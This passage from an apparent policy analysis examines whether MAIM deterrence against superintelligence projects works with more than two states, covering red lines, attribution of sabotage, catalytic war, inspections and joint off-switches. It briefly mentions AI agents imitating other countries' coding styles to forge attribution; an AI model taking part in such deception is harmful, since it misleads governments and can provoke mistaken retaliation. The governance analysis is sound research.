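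But it is an incomplete answer to a point about numbers. In the example above, MAIM's measures would have to cut each state's yearly error rate from 5 percent to about 1 percent to make five states as safe as one. A smaller cut would still help, but Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss how the measures would perform as more governments took part. They also expect norms to become more accepting of sabotage against superintelligence projects, which would make an attack easier to justify both for a threatened superpower and for the most nervous member of a larger group.

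Their concession that Russia might prefer preventive war raises another problem. If Russia no longer expected sabotage or theft to work, it would skip the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. A Russia able to steal the leading model may therefore be less dangerous than one that cannot, which is awkward for a strategy that also calls for AI companies to guard their models more closely.

Bilateral promises would not help much here. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, which could calm the two leaders but would not bind Russia.

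### Holding back while others continue

MAIM also requires states to restrain their own programs, and restraint by two states is worth less if a third continues. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programs could not have come near the frontier, but a long pause would give them time to catch up.

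A state deciding whether to hold back has to estimate what all the others will do. Suppose it values every state holding back at 3, racing at 2, and holding back while another state races at 0. It should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that all the others will too. If there is one other state, and that state is 90 percent reliable, it should hold back. If there are four others, each still 90 percent reliable, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent, and racing becomes slightly better.

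The example uses invented values and omits the option MAIM adds, which is for the leading states to stop a third state's project. For now, the United States could at least slow such a project fairly easily by refusing export licenses for the most advanced chips, so other states would expect it to act. But that leverage may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Third-party defection is therefore a modest problem for a short pause but becomes serious if the pause is long.

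### Pooling the threat

If each threatened state is waiting for another to act, they could agree in advance which one will. Diekmann (1985) concluded that the volunteer's dilemma has a definitive rational strategy only in a version with free communication. Rivals who can talk can choose a saboteur and promise to share the burden of any retaliation. But the others could easily break that promise, because once the attack has succeeded they already have what they wanted.

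The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would extend MAIM to a group of states and build its enforcement into the hardware. Members would set up an international organization that would gather most frontier computing power at a few monitored sites and could cut off any member that broke the rules. Members would also hold remote off-switches, which a minority of them, perhaps 30 percent, could trigger together. As a last resort, a capable state could still bomb the sites, which would be far from cities.

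Voting addresses both waiting and false alarms. Suppose there are ten members and a halt needs three votes. If each member has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, three or more will have one in about 1 percent of years. Under the "any rival" rule, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be 40 percent. If the danger is real and each member is 60 percent likely to vote for a halt, at least three will do so about 99 percent of the time. A state should also have much less to lose by voting under agreed rules than by attacking in secret, which reduces the temptation to wait.

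These figures again assume that governments judge independently, but allied governments share intelligence. Letting each member bomb a site alone also restores the "any rival" rule for the most violent option, so a frightened member that lost the vote could still attack.

Setting up the organization is probably harder than running it. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) let laboratory groups create institutions to enforce cooperation, and found that groups of eight or twelve people, unlike groups of four, almost never succeeded. States have more time to negotiate and much more at stake, but they are similarly tempted to leave the work to others. The Multi-Sovereign strategy would start with Europe's largest economies, or even just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and expand from there. A group of that size might well form, but its off-switches would not cover American or Chinese datacenters.

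The strategy relies on threatened states, including France and Britain, to bring the leaders in by announcing deliberately ambiguous thresholds for intervention. Until the leaders joined, this would add two nuclear-armed governments to the list of possible attackers. Pooled commitments could solve the waiting problem among states that have already joined, but there would first be a period with more separate threats.

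### An older argument about two powers and many

In 1964, scholars of international relations were already arguing over whether the world was more stable with two great powers or with many. Kenneth Waltz's *The Stability of a Bipolar World* favored two powers. It argued that the United States and the Soviet Union each treated events almost anywhere as their own concern, and that constant pressure and recurring crises kept them alert and made them manage their rivalry carefully. The volunteer's dilemma supports Waltz on one point, since a state with only one rival can't count on another state to act against that rival.

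Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued the opposite in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. When there are more states, each has more possible partners and more varied interests, which makes a single all-consuming hostility less likely. Each state also has less attention for any one rival. If a state divides its attention equally among five rivals, each gets a fifth of what a single rival would get. Deutsch and Singer thought that a conflict needs some minimum share of attention before it can escalate to war. They considered two-power systems more unstable than many-power systems, though they did not expect many-power systems to last forever.

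Divided attention could mean fewer false alarms under MAIM, but it could also mean that a government notices an intelligence recursion too late to preempt it. Sabotage itself does not need much of a government's attention, since a small cyber unit can attempt it while the leadership is busy elsewhere.

Neither side of the 1964 debate considered a contest with two leading builders and more than two possible saboteurs. Waltz's reasoning fits the United States and China, which watch each other closely. It is less reassuring about Russia, which could attack either of them while they are focused on each other.

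## Can many states signal to one another and read an attack correctly?

If Russia sabotaged an American AI project while Washington and Beijing were watching each other, Washington might blame Beijing. MAIM depends on governments' ability to understand one another as well as their power to do damage. Before an attack, an AI developer and its government must know which activities will provoke sabotage, which rivals will carry it out, and how far they will go. Afterward, the developer and its government must work out who attacked and why.

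### Whose red line?

Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five states have ten relationships to manage. Each state in a pair has its own red lines for the other, which makes 20 sets. Fewer of these matter in practice, because most states are not trying to build superintelligence. If only two of the five are, each has to keep track of four rivals' red lines, so eight sets matter, compared with two when there are only two states.

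Hendrycks and colleagues want each state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that every government knows of it and knows that the others know. Critics doubt that even two governments could manage this. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a developer moves toward superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. The RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr similarly argued that there is no obvious threshold at which to strike, a point Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The commentary also warned that two sides anxiously watching each other could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Both criticisms concern the United States and China, and neither considers a third state's red lines.

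Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line. If it proves too close to superintelligence, they expect better transparency to let states commit to earlier lines with more room for error. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. The American threat of a nuclear response to a destructive enough cyberattack has no exact threshold, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. They accept that a threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone. They would start with a somewhat ambiguous line and let governments clarify it through continuing talks.

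Precise red lines also have a drawback, since an explicit line shows an opponent how close it can safely come, as Karl Mueller points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

However, the power grid is a weak precedent for the multipolar case, because it involves one country making an ambiguous threat to many possible attackers. Under MAIM, one developer faces ambiguous threats from many countries and has to satisfy the strictest country.

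In a hypothetical case, a company's AI research is scored from 0 to 100 by how much of it runs without human supervision. A rival will attack if the score passes its red line, which the company thinks is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. If the company will accept a 10 percent risk of attack, it can go up to 10. With four such rivals, whose red lines are independent of one another, it has to stop at about 2.6, where the chance of crossing none of them is 0.974^4, or roughly 0.9.

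Ambiguity therefore deters more when there are more rivals, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja up to a point. But a company that risks attack at 2.6 may decide that restraint won't protect it much and start hiding its work. If the four rivals agreed on a line at 40, the company could safely do far more and would have less reason to hide. Talks are more useful with four rivals than with one, though agreement is harder to reach. The problem would mostly disappear if all four already feared the same thing, such as a recursion, and drew the line in the same place.

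The leading state may also want to signal its intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and wants to convince its rival that it won't abuse that advantage, so that the rival has no reason to start a preventive war. The paper adapts earlier games in which a defender tries to show that it is willing to fight, but here the leader tries to show that it is willing to hold back. Only the leader knows whether it really is. It can send a costly signal, for example by tying its own hands or by giving something up in advance.

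The model has two states. With more than two, the choice of signal would also affect which rivals are reassured. Opening a datacenter to international inspectors could reassure every rival at once, but sharing a powerful AI model with China alone would leave Russia facing two stronger states.

### Watching more than one rival

A red line is useful only if other states can see when a developer crosses it. In his August 2025 commentary for AI Frontiers, Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that they can. Chips, computing power and datacenters are imperfect signs of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than comparable American ones. Progress may also come too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and it is spread over many laboratories.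 Finally, a spy who monitors a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so monitoring raises tension.

States that can't see each other's AI projects clearly could raise false alarms or miss real bids for superintelligence. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence.

Arnold mentions laboratories in allied European countries, such as Mistral in France, but only as more places for Chinese intelligence to watch. He doesn't consider what France or Russia would do with its own intelligence.

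Several intelligence services are more likely than one to notice a hidden project. But the service that notices still has to convince the others, which may suspect it of trying to provoke an attack. A state with weak intelligence services is also easier to deceive. Someone who wanted an American datacenter sabotaged could pass false evidence of a recursion to whichever government was most likely to act on it.

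Hendrycks and Khoja answer Arnold with their general reply that the race itself is to blame, but they add that MAIM gives states a reason to accept monitoring they would otherwise refuse. This is plausible for the two leaders, which both have projects to protect. Russia has less to protect, so it would have to want the monitoring for what it could learn about the others.

### Working out who did it

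Suppose someone sabotages a training run at an American company. If China is the only rival capable of it, investigators need no forensic evidence to identify the culprit once they have ruled out an accident or a disgruntled employee.

Now let there be four capable rivals, all equally suspect at first. Investigators find evidence, perhaps a piece of code, that is three times as likely to turn up if state A did it as if any of the others did. The probability that A is guilty is then

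3 / (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 50 percent.

With only two suspects, investigators would be 75 percent sure of A's guilt on the same evidence. To be 90 percent sure with four, they would need evidence 27 times more likely if A was guilty than if another suspect was.

Strong evidence of who attacked may become harder to find. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's coding style and methods of operation, and they ask whom a victim should punish when a swarm of AI agents has no clear operator. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) also warns that confident attribution could become impossible. If the possibility of forgery meant that the code was only one and a half times as likely to appear if A were guilty as if A were innocent, the probability of A's guilt would fall from 50 percent to 33 percent. Imitation matters most when there is a third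 country to imitate.

Mueller argues that nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because the United States would detect the attack and very few states could carry it out. Subtler sabotage might stay secret, though he adds that an attack small enough to hide may also do less damage. He writes mainly about the United States and China, but notes that most of his analysis also applies to other states, non-state attackers and even AI companies that attack their competitors. Covert sabotage therefore has the most possible suspects, and it is near the bottom of the escalation ladder, where MAIM's warnings are supposed to come from.

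Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM can deter without attribution. A company that expects to lose a training run has a reason to hold back no matter who would destroy it, and a saboteur that expects to stay hidden may be more willing to act. But the victim's government may still want to punish someone, and it could choose the wrong country.

### When a third state starts the fight

Cold War strategists called this danger "catalytic" war, meaning a war that a third party sets off between two others. According to *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Hayes, 2018), American strategists in the 1950s worried that a minor nuclear power, by which they meant China, might provoke a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn reasoned that the instigator would suffer the least damage and come out relatively stronger. *A theory of catalytic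 war* (Kobe, 1962) formalized the idea, using matrices that Hayes says covered, among other things, whom each country would suspect and whom it would retaliate against.

In Hayes's account, the worry faded in the 1960s because both superpowers could inflict overwhelming damage on any state that tried it. It returned after the Cold War as more states acquired nuclear weapons. Hayes is mainly concerned with terrorists as the catalyst. He argues that nuclear-armed states share few rules for a crisis and that each would respond partly to what it expected the others to do, so a crisis becomes less predictable as more of them join.

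None of this work is about AI, but it applies easily to AI. Russia could sabotage an American training run and leave traces that pointed to China. The attack would delay the American project, and if the United States then struck Chinese datacenters, Russia would have set back both countries ahead of it. The old safeguard would be weaker, because the victims can punish an instigator only if they identify it.

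More suspects do not always make a mistaken war more likely, though. Suppose Washington assigns a gain of 100 to punishing the guilty state and a loss of 150 to striking an innocent one. It should retaliate only if it is more than 60 percent sure who is guilty. With four suspects and the evidence described above, it is 50 percent sure that China did it, so it holds back. With two suspects, it is 75 percent sure and strikes, in this case mistakenly. If it suspects only China, it would strike without any evidence. The danger is therefore greatest when a government faces several capable rivals but considers only one of them.

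In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1960, Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to found deterrence theory, wrote that accidents and mischief can trigger a war, but that decisions cause it. He suggested that governments constrain the decisions that follow an accident as well as try to prevent accidents. After a sabotaged training run, a government could promise to investigate for some weeks before retaliating. That would be hard to promise with nuclear missiles on the way, but a government does not have to respond to a ruined training run within minutes. The delay would still put the government at a disadvantage if the suspect's own project was moving ahead.

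### A message without a sender

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that if talks fail to establish which behavior is unacceptable, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". This is hard to reconcile with their claim that MAIM does not depend on attribution. A developer only has to expect a loss to be deterred, but it has to know what it did wrong to understand a message, and whom to talk to if it wants to negotiate. In their TIME article, the MAIM authors assume a known sender, since they want the United States to make clear that a rival's destabilizing project will provoke retaliation.

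If only two states were involved, China could sabotage an American project, deny it in public and still expect Washington to understand, because nobody else could have done it. With four possible saboteurs, China would have to choose between leaving no trace, in which case Washington might not know whose red line it had crossed, and identifying itself, which would invite retaliation.

China could show why it attacked through its choice of target. If it wrecked only the experiments in autonomous AI research, the developer could guess the reason without knowing who attacked. This works if every rival objects to the same activity. It works less well if one rival fears autonomous AI research and another fears any large training run with military uses, because the developer won't know how much it has to give up.

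China could also deny the attack in public and admit it to Washington privately. But a state that had done nothing might claim responsibility to win concessions. To prove its claim, the real saboteur would have to reveal details of how it got in, which would help the United States keep it out next time.

If the sabotage looks like an ordinary software fault, the target won't recognize it as a signal, and its engineers will fix the fault and start again.

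Hendrycks and Khoja propose using escalation to communicate only in the worst case, when other communication has failed. The inconsistency therefore affects MAIM's fallback more than its main plan, which is for governments to talk. But the fallback is least reliable where it would matter most, in a crisis among several states that had never agreed on their red lines.

### One inspection system instead of many threats

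Hendrycks and his coauthors recommend multilateral talks about red lines, datacenter inspections, AI systems to assist the inspectors, and joint off-switches. Together, these measures would make much of this guesswork unnecessary.

Shared inspection needs fewer arrangements than separate spying. If ten states were all trying to build superintelligence and each watched the other nine, there would be 90 monitoring efforts. A common inspectorate would need access to ten countries and could send every state the same report. If only two of the ten were trying to build it, separate spying would take 18 monitoring efforts, while the inspectorate would need access to two countries.

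*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that even when the parties to an agreement have clearly defined a condition, it can be difficult to produce evidence that all of them accept. If each state had an independent 90 percent chance of believing the inspectors, the chance that every state believed them would be 59 percent in a group of five and 35 percent in a group of ten.

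Technology could help with part of this. A cryptographic signature is a digital stamp that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might oversee AI models in use, rates signing as the strongest mechanism for an agreement among several jurisdictions. Signing holds up against uncooperative operators, and states can verify signatures across borders once they recognize the signer, the system of keys and the rules for checking. A tenth state can check the same signature as the first nine with little extra work. The political difficulty comes at the start, when the ten governments have to agree on who signs.

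Signatures would not answer Arnold's point about algorithms. A group of researchers can make an important discovery without a large datacenter, so some proposals would restrict research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such restrictions, especially inside countries that had signed an agreement. Checking research would probably be more intrusive than counting chips. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so closely connected that monitoring would expose both economic and military secrets. A state might be willing to expose its secrets to one rival in return for the same access, but not to nine. Vaynman and Volpe would settle for a "cartel" of leading states and companies that enforced standards for telling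 military AI from civilian AI.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred policies, and finds that many recur. Enforcement is less settled. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model for an AI inspectorate, works by consent, cannot enforce its findings on its own and belongs to a system that took decades to build. Hendrycks and Khoja would keep the threat of sabotage in reserve for this reason. Members would at least all learn of a violation at the same moment from an inspectorate's report, though each might still wait for another to act.

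Joint off-switches would make clear who had ordered a halt, which covert sabotage does not. The states that triggered it would be on record and could say which activity they objected to, and the developer would know whom to talk to. But the switches would also be a tempting target, because a hacker who stole the keys could shut down datacenters in several countries and leave the member states suspecting one another. This is the catalytic danger on a larger scale.

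### Who would have to join

The United States and China would have to join the inspection system because they have most of the computing power. Countries that host large datacenters, such as the UAE, would have to let inspectors in. Russia has little to inspect, but its consent matters because it could attack a project that the inspectors had approved. The system would be of some use even without Russia, because if members could show one another that they were keeping their promises, investigators of an unexplained attack would have fewer likely suspects.

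*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests that agreement among states will get harder. For now, the United States and China are the main AI developers and the dominant powers, so their allies might join an agreement between them. If development spreads, an agreement will have to satisfy more governments, and if more countries stop aligning with either power, the two leaders will no longer be able to bring those countries into it.

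That favors starting with two countries and adding others. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal for the United States and China to begin talks immediately, which would establish an initial international AI agency by 2028. The paper's own design would combine checks built into chips with IAEA-style audits when someone disputes the results. The chips would run these checks locally, so inspectors would learn less about the owner's other work.

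The first steps could be smaller than an agency. Washington and Beijing would need a definition of intelligence recursion that an inspector could apply, and they could show it to Russia and the main host countries before finalizing it. All of these states would also need a channel for asking about suspicious failures and denying responsibility for them. A denial proves little by itself, but it would remind the victim that there are other suspects. These arrangements would have to be in place before a crisis because, as *The Closing Window* warns, a conflict between the United States and China could rule out even basic diplomacy.
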